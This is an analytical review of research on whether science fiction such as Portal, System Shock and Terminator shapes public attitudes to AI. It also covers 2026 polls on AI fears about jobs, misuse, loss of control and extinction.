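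In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested whether a film could give people a working idea of a machine they had never encountered. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, a household robot looks after a retired jewel thief with mild dementia. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, a man says he is building a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

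Students who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale and was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. Priming is unlikely to explain an effect that lasted this long. But the students were not significantly more willing to use a robot, with a difference of 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 points after two weeks. Because there were so few students, the immediate result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

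The researchers instead emphasise an indirect effect. They multiplied the film's effect on clarity (1.00) by the relation between clarity and feeling that robot carers suited one's principles (0.38), and by the relation between that feeling and willingness to use a robot (0.79). The product, 0.30, was statistically significant, and the equivalent figure two weeks later was 0.32.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the choice of film was randomized. The other two numbers are correlations, and students who already liked the idea of robot carers may have reported both a clearer picture and more willingness to use one. Appel and colleagues also point out that a clearer idea of a machine may put some people off, which could explain the small overall effect. A film about a murderous robot might make people's ideas just as clear but make them less willing to use one.

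### Audiences that choose and argue back

In all these theories, the audience is fairly passive. Other researchers think that people choose what they watch, argue with it and use it for their own purposes. If so, people often form their opinions first and refer to fiction afterward, and two people can draw opposite lessons from the same story.

Roberts and colleagues found examples of this in 17 interviews about genetics with 37 people, most of them in family groups. A woman they call Gina disliked genetically modified crops and said they were "like Frankenstein". A man they call Dwayne thought such crops were necessary to feed the world, and made the same comparison to mock people who worry about them. *Frankenstein* gave two people who disagreed a comparison that each expected the interviewer to understand, but it is unlikely to have caused both opinions in any simple way.

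Another family joked about *Jurassic World*, in which a genetically engineered dinosaur escapes from its enclosure. The mother said it was bound to, and the father thought the scientist responsible needed "a visit from health and safety". They clearly knew that the plot required the escape, and players of *Portal* presumably know that its plot requires GLaDOS to be dangerous.

Few people were interviewed, and some may have been careful about what they said because the researcher was also a health professional. Only three of the interviews discussed a film or series at length. People who can joke about a story may still be influenced by it, since Green and Brock's readers were influenced even when they believed they were reading fiction. The interviews are good evidence that people use stories selectively, but they cannot rule out that the same stories also changed some of their beliefs.

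### How large is the effect?

Braddock and Dillard (2016) averaged the results of many studies in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* and found that people exposed to a story held beliefs and attitudes closer to those it implied. The correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the last figure comes from only five studies. A correlation of 0.19 means exposure to the story accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's attitudes.

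*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis of 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 people. The table shows its main average effects in standard deviations. If an interval includes zero, the true average effect could be zero.

| Comparison by Rahmani and colleagues | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story against no message or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
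| – in laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| – in field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| – measured immediately | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| – measured after more than a day | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| – made mainly to entertain | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| Story against a non-narrative message with the same content | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

An effect of 0.24 is moderate. If half the people who had not seen a story agreed with some statement, about 59% of those who had seen it would agree. The average effect in field experiments, where people watch or listen in conditions closer to ordinary life, is smaller and would put the figure at about 54%. The field figure is probably the better guide to a film that someone watches at home, half attentively, as one of many films they see.

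The effects also last longer than priming alone would predict, though they declined in nearly all the studies that measured the same story's effects both early and late. Comparing the immediate and delayed averages makes the effects look almost permanent, but the two averages come largely from different studies.

One of the coding rules may have made the averages too high. For studies that had no prediction about which way a story would push people, Rahmani and colleagues counted the size of the change and ignored its direction. Sizes can't be negative, so random variation in those studies would have raised the average instead of cancelling out. They don't say how many results this affected.

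The analysis covers radio, television and film, so it excludes novels like *Neuromancer* and games like *System Shock* and *Portal*. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) reports a small average effect across 25 studies but no significant effect for printed stories, which suggests that novels may have little effect. However, the health stories in such studies tend to be short, and a novel that someone chooses and reads for a week may work differently. Games might have larger effects than films because the player acts as well as watches, but none of these analyses measured that.

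The averages also concern fairly specific opinions. Rahmani and colleagues found few examples of stories changing people's broad values. Only four studies measured whether a story changed how important people thought an issue was, and their average effect (0.16) could easily be due to chance. This shortage of evidence matters for AI because a story could make people rank AI higher among their concerns without changing how dangerous they think it is.

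### When frightening stories have unexpected effects

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) reported three experiments on the effects of dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a government that makes children fight to the death. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics or people's belief that they could influence it.

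People in the experiments seem to have learned more from what the heroes do than from how bad the fictional world is. The experiments did not look at AI, but if the finding applies to AI stories, players of *System Shock* might become more willing to approve of drastic action against a dangerous machine without becoming more worried that one will exist. The heroes of *Portal* and *System Shock* act alone and break things, which is a poor model for dealing with a real AI system.

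Frightening stories about a technology can also coexist with enthusiasm for it. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not exist yet, mind uploading (copying a person's consciousness into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). The television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned as servants and repeatedly electrocuted. Yet people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing mind uploading. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale, and about half that for terraforming.

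A film may change what people believe about a technology by demonstrating it. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, argues that showing a technology in use makes it seem feasible and desirable, even when the plot is a warning. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that helped create excitement about virtual reality. This could also apply to AI characters such as SHODAN, who is terrifying but extremely capable.

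The researchers also used the survey to test whether absorption explains the link between watching science fiction and supporting a technology. It seemed to for terraforming, but it did not for mind uploading. However, they asked only regular viewers how absorbed they felt and gave everyone else a score of zero, so their measure of absorption partly measured viewing. Following science and technology news predicted support for both technologies more strongly than watching science fiction did, and it also predicted the belief that people would develop them.

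### What surveys and experiments miss

The surveys on gene editing and mind uploading each collected answers only once, so they cannot show whether the viewing or the opinion came first. Any comparison of fans with everyone else has the same limit. Something else, such as curiosity, could also cause both, and adjusting for age, education and politics accounts only for differences the researchers measured. It seems unlikely that many people choose television programmes because of their views on terraforming, but a general liking for gadgets and space could easily affect both what they watch and what they think of the technology.

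Experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning who sees the story, but the participants have usually seen many similar stories already. Appel and colleagues excluded students who already knew either film, but they could not find students who had never seen a fictional robot, and their control group had presumably grown up with *Star Wars*. An experiment like this measures what one more film adds to hundreds of earlier ones. If cultivation is right and the effect comes from cumulative exposure, the experiment could find almost no effect even if fiction as a whole had greatly changed people's beliefs.

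Experiments can also exaggerate a story's effect, because participants usually have to watch it, while people at home can choose a different film if they dislike the idea of one. Rahmani and colleagues think the main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them, so a story reaches people who would avoid a lecture. None of the experiments they collected compared stories with other messages while letting participants refuse.

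A better study would combine the two methods. Researchers could recruit a large panel, ask them about AI and their viewing habits, and then offer a random half free access to a set of AI stories for a year. The others would get equally good stories without AI. Participants could choose whether to watch, and would answer the same questions again immediately after the year ended, some months later, and a year or two after that. A third group could get documentaries with the same information, to test whether the story itself matters. Using several stories would keep the result from depending on one film, and varying who owns the machine would show whether a corporate villain affects trust in companies.

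Such a study would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the average in field experiments. If only half of those offered the stories watched them, the average effect across the group would be half as large, and the study would need about 5,000 people in each group. Even then, a year of stories is short compared with the decades over which cultivation is supposed to work.

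Researchers could run a cheaper study using the coming television series of *Neuromancer*. They could question people before it starts, give a randomly chosen group a free subscription, and question everyone again after the last episode and a year later.

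## Do films and games about AI change what people think of AI?

Researchers have surveyed people about science fiction and AI, shown them pictures of famous film villains, and in one case questioned the same people twice, six months apart. The effects they found were mostly small and differed between groups.

None of these studies isolates the effect of GLaDOS, SHODAN or Wintermute. One survey lists *Portal* among other items, and the rest of the evidence concerns science fiction in general or characters such as Skynet. Nearly all of it also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before which few people had used an AI that could hold a conversation.

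### What Americans made of *Portal*

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, using quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. They asked how realistic and how positive the AI was in 15 films, series and games, including the *Portal* games. The table gives the results for *Portal* and four other titles, leaving out people who were not sure or who found a portrayal both positive and negative.

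| Title | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Portal* games | 36.6% | 42.6% | 31.0% | 14.8% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 43.8% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 19.0% |
| *Terminator* films | 35.1% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| *Wall-E* | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.7% | 9.0% |

Respondents found *Portal* about as realistic as the *Terminator* films, and twice as many called its AI positive as called it negative. The positive ratings are surprising because the AI, GLaDOS, gasses its own staff. Some respondents may have been thinking of its jokes, or of the sequel, in which it lets Chell go. Others may never have played either game.

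Nader and colleagues do not say whether respondents had to know a title before rating it, or how many people rated each one. The share who were not sure how realistic *Portal* was (20.8%) is almost the same as for *2001* (21.5%), although HAL is much better known than GLaDOS. If everybody had rated every title honestly, *Portal* should have had far more "not sure" answers. Either the survey asked only people who knew the game, or many people guessed.

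The figures are weak evidence in both cases. Based on 2018 data, a sample of this size would include at most about 60 people who had played *Portal 2* on Steam. Console players and people who had watched someone else play would add somewhat to that number. With 60 people, each percentage could easily be off by 12 points, so the gap between 36.6% and 42.6% would be within the margin of error. The four printed percentages for *Portal*'s positivity also add up to 101%, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

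The researchers also held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from works including *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Portal*. They report no reactions to GLaDOS in particular. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to cause it by accident while trying to optimise some product. Another said that AI would not cause a doomsday but that somebody might cause one with AI. These two comments are good short descriptions of misalignment and misuse.

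### Entertainment and belief in a takeover

In a survey by Nader and colleagues, about 46% of respondents said they got information about AI from entertainment. The researchers found no significant link between this and thinking that AI could take over the world. If films teach people to fear a takeover, we would expect those respondents to believe in one more often.

These respondents were more likely to think that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance. The odds ratio (the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds in another) was 1.39 for each belief. But people who got information from the news had odds ratios of 1.45 and 1.57, respectively, for the same two beliefs. Many respondents used both sources, and people who pay any attention to AI will probably select more items from a list of things it can do.

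The researchers did report that people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world (p = .005). If there were no real link, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 200 surveys. Anyone can check the result using the researchers' published counts.

Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. Dividing the number who thought so by the number who did not gives odds of 0.31 (108/347) for the first group and 0.23 (33/142) for the second. The ratio of these odds is 1.34.

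If opinions about realism made no difference, both groups should contain the same share of believers as the two combined, 22.4% (141 of 630). That would be about 102 people in the larger group and 39 in the smaller, and the actual counts differ from these by only six people. A chi-square test, which compares actual counts with expected ones, gives a p-value of about .19, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in nearly one survey out of five. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.87 to 2.07, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

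The researchers may have run their test on different groups. Another 592 people took neither side on realism or did not answer. The article gives a total of 228 respondents who chose the takeover option, so 87 of these 592 must have chosen it. Including these 592 people as a third group gives a p-value of about .001, which also differs from the printed figure. For the article's four other comparisons, recalculating from two groups gives p-values fairly close to the printed ones, so the takeover figure may be a misprint.

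The same subtraction works for jobs and surveillance, and the results suggest why the third group would distort the test.

| Thought that AI could… | Found portrayals realistic (455) | Found them unrealistic (175) | Took neither side or gave no answer (592) |
|---|---|---|---|
| take over the world | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 43% |
| run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 37% |

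People with no view on realism chose each of the three options less often than any other group, probably because they had thought less about AI or were rushing through the survey. Comparing them with everyone else is therefore better evidence about interest in AI than about the effect of films.

People who found the portrayals realistic don't seem especially frightened. Among those who took a side on both questions, 83% of people who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. Even if people who found the portrayals realistic were clearly more likely to expect an AI takeover, that would not show that films had caused the belief, since someone who already expects a takeover will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic.

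### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They used a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results on the website Good Authority.

They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition. They also asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. If a reminder of *The Terminator* were enough to frighten people, the half asked about films first should have been more opposed. Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend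 on whether its name included the words "killer robots".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most avid viewers were even more opposed if they answered the film questions first. People choose what they watch, so the link between viewing and opposition could have many causes. But the order of the questions was random, so its effect on the avid viewers is better evidence that fiction itself affected their answers. That effect may have lasted only a few minutes, and the evidence for it comes from a small part of the sample.

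*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on AI in science fiction, mentions that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This could be because the stories influenced their viewers or because pessimists prefer *Terminator*.

Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans' opposition came from legitimate fears about the weapons and had little to do with films. When asked for their reasons, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but a survey of this size could miss a modest one. If about half of each group opposed the weapons, the survey would have missed a real difference of six percentage points about half the time. In field experiments on other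 subjects, stories have an average effect of only about four points.

Opinions on these weapons can change. In a reply to Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that support rose in his research when he presented the weapons as more necessary. A military reason for having them seems to affect people more than a two-word reminder of a film.

The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger has warned against blaming science fiction for public worries. She argued in 2010 that scientists use it as an alibi to dismiss people's concerns about a technology without answering them. Young and Carpenter's results support her, at least on this subject.

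### The same people six months apart

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on whether people favoured developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They predicted each person's later score from the earlier score, from how often the person watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology, and from characteristics such as party, religion, education and gender. Because they accounted for the earlier score, a link between watching science fiction and the later score would reflect a change in support during those months.

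They found almost no such link. Each step up a four-level scale of viewing was associated with a 0.02-point change in support (standard error 0.03). People who watched science fiction nearly every day therefore moved about 0.06 points further in favour of AI than people who seldom watched it (95% interval −0.12 to 0.24). The corresponding difference for technology news was a statistically significant 0.30 points.

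This makes a large effect over six months unlikely, in either direction. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a lifetime of viewing. If seeing *The Terminator* as a teenager in 1984 changed someone's view of AI, that change was more than 35 years old by March 2020, and the method counts it as part of their starting score.

In the raw figures from March, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more work on developing AI, against 55% of people who did not watch it, according to the University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence* (2020). But after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for background and other media habits, the remaining difference was 0.04 points per step and was not significant. Most of the fans' enthusiasm seems to come from other things about them, such as education or trust in scientists.

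The researchers also tested whether the three habits interacted. Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of AI than those who watched none (2.89 points against 2.30). But science fiction fans who regularly talked about technology were much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). The researchers suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, made fiction's friendly machines seem more plausible to fans, while conversations may have dwelt on the frightening ones, which are more fun to discuss.

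These explanations are guesses, because nobody recorded what people talked about. The gaps also matter less than they seem to. Adding all three combinations raised the share of variation the model explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. The published coefficients reproduce the large gaps only for people who score lowest on the third habit, so the fans who turned against AI are people who talk about technology nearly every day but hardly ever follow news about it, and there can't be many of them.

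The effects almost cancel out for someone who does all three nearly every day. That person would score about 0.09 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than someone who does none of them. The coefficients for the separate habits add up to −0.09 points. Science fiction combined with news adds 0.54, conversation combined with news adds 0.45, and science fiction combined with conversation subtracts 0.81.

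In March the researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 13% mentioned some danger, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% mentioned progress. *Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times among the 1,936 respondents, and HAL or *2001* came up ten times. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to mention danger. The article gives an odds ratio of 10.02 for naming a film, but that must be a misprint, since the coefficient beside it (0.28) corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.32 for each step up the viewing scale.

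People who thought of danger supported AI 0.26 points less than others did. Those who thought of science fiction supported it about as much as everyone else, and only about 1% of respondents mentioned both. Someone who mentions Skynet when AI comes up is therefore not necessarily afraid of AI.

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

The March survey also contained an experiment, described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). Everyone read a short definition of AI. People were also randomly assigned to read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, that it brought many dangers and could end humanity, both statements, or neither. Separately, they saw no pictures, pictures of the assistants Alexa and Siri, pictures of two friendly-looking household robots, or pictures of film villains. The villains were a Terminator robot with the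 Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from a 2015 *Avengers* film.

The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but the text had a slight effect. Average support was 2.59 out of 4 among people who read the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, whose average was 2.50.

The combination of text and pictures did make a difference. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful statement and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening one and saw Skynet and Ultron. The researchers suggest that people needed a text with a similar message to know what to conclude from the pictures. If so, a picture of the Terminator might make an article about AI going wrong more frightening, but would have little effect on its own.

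The half-point gap probably exaggerates the effect. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each, one for each combination of four texts and four sets of pictures. Even if the texts and pictures had no effect, those two groups would have differed by about 0.3 points on average by chance. The test for the combination allows for the number of groups, and its p-value of .01 suggests a real effect. But the gap mixes the effect of the villains with that of the frightening text, so we can't tell from it how much Skynet contributed.

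A logo and two stills are also a poor substitute for a film. Most participants had presumably known the Terminator for years, so the picture could remind them of the story but was unlikely to add anything new. The experiment measured their opinions straight away, so it can't show whether any change lasted.

The university's figures, the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues and the six-month study all come from the same survey, so their agreement that science fiction alone has little effect should not count as three separate findings.

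### What the reviews and newer studies add

The best direct evidence linking science fiction to fear of AI is a representative survey of 1,541 American adults that Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee published in 2017. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, but the correlation was only 0.06, so viewing accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in fear.

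In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) cite that correlation but still conclude that negative portrayals significantly increase fear and anxiety about AI. Their review does not support a claim that strong. It covers nine studies according to its summary but eight according to its results, and it leaves out Young and Carpenter's experiment and the March 2020 survey. Several of the works it includes, such as a philosophical book and an analysis of newspaper articles, did not measure how science fiction affects its audience.

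The review may also have counted one survey twice. It credits a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics with finding that about 26% of people were afraid of robots and AI, but Pintér attributes that figure to Liang and Lee. Duan and colleagues' description of the 2020 survey that included *Portal* gives the odds ratios of 1.39 for people who learned about AI from entertainment, but omits the higher ones for people who learned about it from the news.

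Pintér's review covers English-language research published up to 2025 and is more cautious. He concludes that people use science fiction as a shared reference when they think about AI, and that its influence depends heavily on context. He says that experiments and long-term studies are scarce. The review describes no experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to watch a film about a dangerous AI or play a game about one. The film that Appel and colleagues showed to students was about a household robot that befriends an old man.

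Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Afterwards, 77.3% thought that mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half thought that a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, we don't know what the students thought beforehand. They might have given the same answers without seeing any films.

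A newer survey suggests that science fiction viewers expect AI to have powerful effects, both good and bad. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) asked 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction supported AI art more but were also more likely to believe that the generators would take jobs. The survey on gene editing found the same mixture of hope and worry. The AI art study's experiment used Twitter posts instead of stories, so it doesn't show that fiction caused either view.

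All these studies were about machines, and none tested whether a story about a corrupt company makes people trust real companies less. In the March 2020 survey, which came close, about 61% of respondents trusted technology companies to develop and use AI, compared with 35% for the federal government. The university did not report whether science fiction viewers answered differently. These figures give little sign that stories like *System Shock* have made the public distrust the owners of AI, although trust might have been even higher without those stories.

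### Which futures people can picture

Lilla Vicsek and Róbert Pintér think researchers have paid too much attention to fear. Stories might affect which futures people can imagine without changing what they expect. Their paper *Envisioning AI futures* (2026) reports interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or technology. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, regardless of how likely it was, and asked separately what the student expected.

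The 60 students described bad futures easily. Many mentioned *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a film as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to know the rest. Their good futures were vague or close to the present, such as one with robots that wash the dishes. Over half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

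Few of them expected the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated a real problem. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few said the films' relentless negativity had made them more positive about AI.

The students' answers also show why asking people what they have watched may miss some of fiction's influence. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers only from friends or internet jokes. A survey would count these people as unexposed, although they know the story's main idea as well as many fans do. If most people have absorbed the idea this way, comparing viewers with non-viewers will show little difference, even if the films have had a large effect on both groups.

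The interviews can't show that films caused the gap between bad and good futures. People asked to imagine an extreme future are likely to mention a film, and disasters may be easier to describe than contentment for reasons unrelated to science fiction. The sample is also small, young and well educated. But the distinction between imagining a future and expecting it helps explain the surveys, in which people who readily name Skynet support AI about as much as everyone else.

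Experience with real AI seems to weaken fiction's influence on what people think of AI. In the earlier interviews, several students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about what AI might become. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the films now looked exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a program could already talk so fluently.

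## What do people expect of AI today, and where do they get it from?

More Americans are worried than excited about AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

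In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared this result with four other surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the size of the gap varied. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% saw more harm and 9% saw more good. Quinnipiac University made people choose between harm and good in their day-to-day lives, and in March 55% chose harm and 34% good. Much of the apparent difference in enthusiasm, 9% against 34%, probably comes from the lack of a middle answer in Quinnipiac's question.

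Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. He left out panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov also relies on people who signed up. It weights their answers to match the population, but its trends are probably still more reliable than its exact percentages.

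### Jobs, politics and medicine

Job losses are the most widely expected harm. In Pew's survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the figure at 79% for the next ten years. Far fewer people worry about losing their own job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

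Chapman University asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. In its spring 2026 survey, AI fears reached the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI damaging the environment, jobs and personal relationships ranked lower but still made the top 25.

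Misinformation and surveillance also worry most people when a pollster mentions them. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about the effects of technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

People's hopes are mostly about science and medicine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found optimism about scientific advances alongside the worry about jobs, and people in the Chapman survey were more hopeful than afraid about technology that could extend life or produce clean energy. *Neuromancer*, *System Shock* and *Portal* show few such benefits. Wintermute has Case's damaged nerves repaired, but also has a poison planted in him.

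The public shows little concern that AI systems might suffer, though the stories raise the possibility. When the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, this one worried them least. In *Portal 2*, GLaDOS seems to contain a woman whom the company forced into the machine, but few people appear to have applied that idea to real software.

### Rogue machines or bad owners?

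Losing control of AI is a mainstream worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in late September 2026. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

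However, more people worry about misuse of AI than about a rogue machine. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In *System Shock*, Edward Diego represents the first danger and SHODAN the second. People whose expectations came mainly from *The Terminator* would presumably have chosen the agents. But the third who did choose them are still a large group, and the question made respondents rank two dangers that can occur together.

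People also favour different remedies from those in the games, where the hero breaks in and destroys the machine. In the same poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed progress.

### How many people expect extinction?

What people say they expect of AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask them. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, it asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First asked how large the risk was in a poll for *Politico*, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac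 asked whether people were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival".

| Source | Respondents | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Anadolu Agency | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
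| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 46% and 73% figures come from differently worded questions, so they don't show a rise in concern. It is much easier to worry about something that could potentially threaten survival than about something that will end it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since a person may think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned because it would be so bad. The *Politico* poll avoids that problem because its question was about risk, but 26 of its 63 points come from people who chose "moderate", the sort of answer people give when they haven't thought much about a subject. At the other end, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Many of them presumably still save for retirement, so their answer may express alarm more than a forecast.

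### What people bring up themselves

A survey that lists possible fears can suggest them to respondents, so it helps to know what people mention unprompted. In 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open conversations with people about AI. Among Americans, the accuracy and bias of information was the second most common topic. British participants raised 14 themes, including help with everyday tasks, unreliable information, fairness and online harms. Participants volunteered to chat with a machine, so the people most hostile to AI probably stayed away.

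A British poll from the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 suggests a similar order of priorities, even though the news was full of extinction warnings. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. This is weaker evidence than an open conversation would give, because people seem to have chosen from a set of answers.

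Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, saying "People relate to that", and added that he didn't know where AI would end up. He has a good reason to worry about AI that has nothing to do with Skynet, and seems to mention the film mainly because everyone knows it.

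### Votes against data centers

AI data centers have drawn opposition that owes little to fiction. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

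Polls had given similar results months earlier. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Higher electricity bills are not among the harms that SHODAN, GLaDOS and Wintermute cause. Some voters may have used a local measure to express a wider dislike of AI, since most had no other chance to vote on it, but the arguments they heard were about their own towns.

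### Other countries

British opinion resembles American opinion. In April 2026, Opinium surveyed more than 4,500 people for King's College London, drawn from the general public, students, young adults and employers (Desmarais, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, 2026). Seven in ten members of the public were worried about the economic effects of AI, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026). Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed (ITPro, *British public deeply fearful of AI*). In a separate survey, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, which King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) attributes largely to concerns about privacy and security.

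The concerns in a Polish survey from May 2023 are much more like science fiction. Ipsos interviewed 1,008 people, and their main concerns were that AI could take human form (48%), become independent of humans (47%) or form close relationships with them (45%), according to SWPS University. But the survey was part of a study of AI in films and series, which probably influenced the questions. It is also more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of how Poles see AI now.

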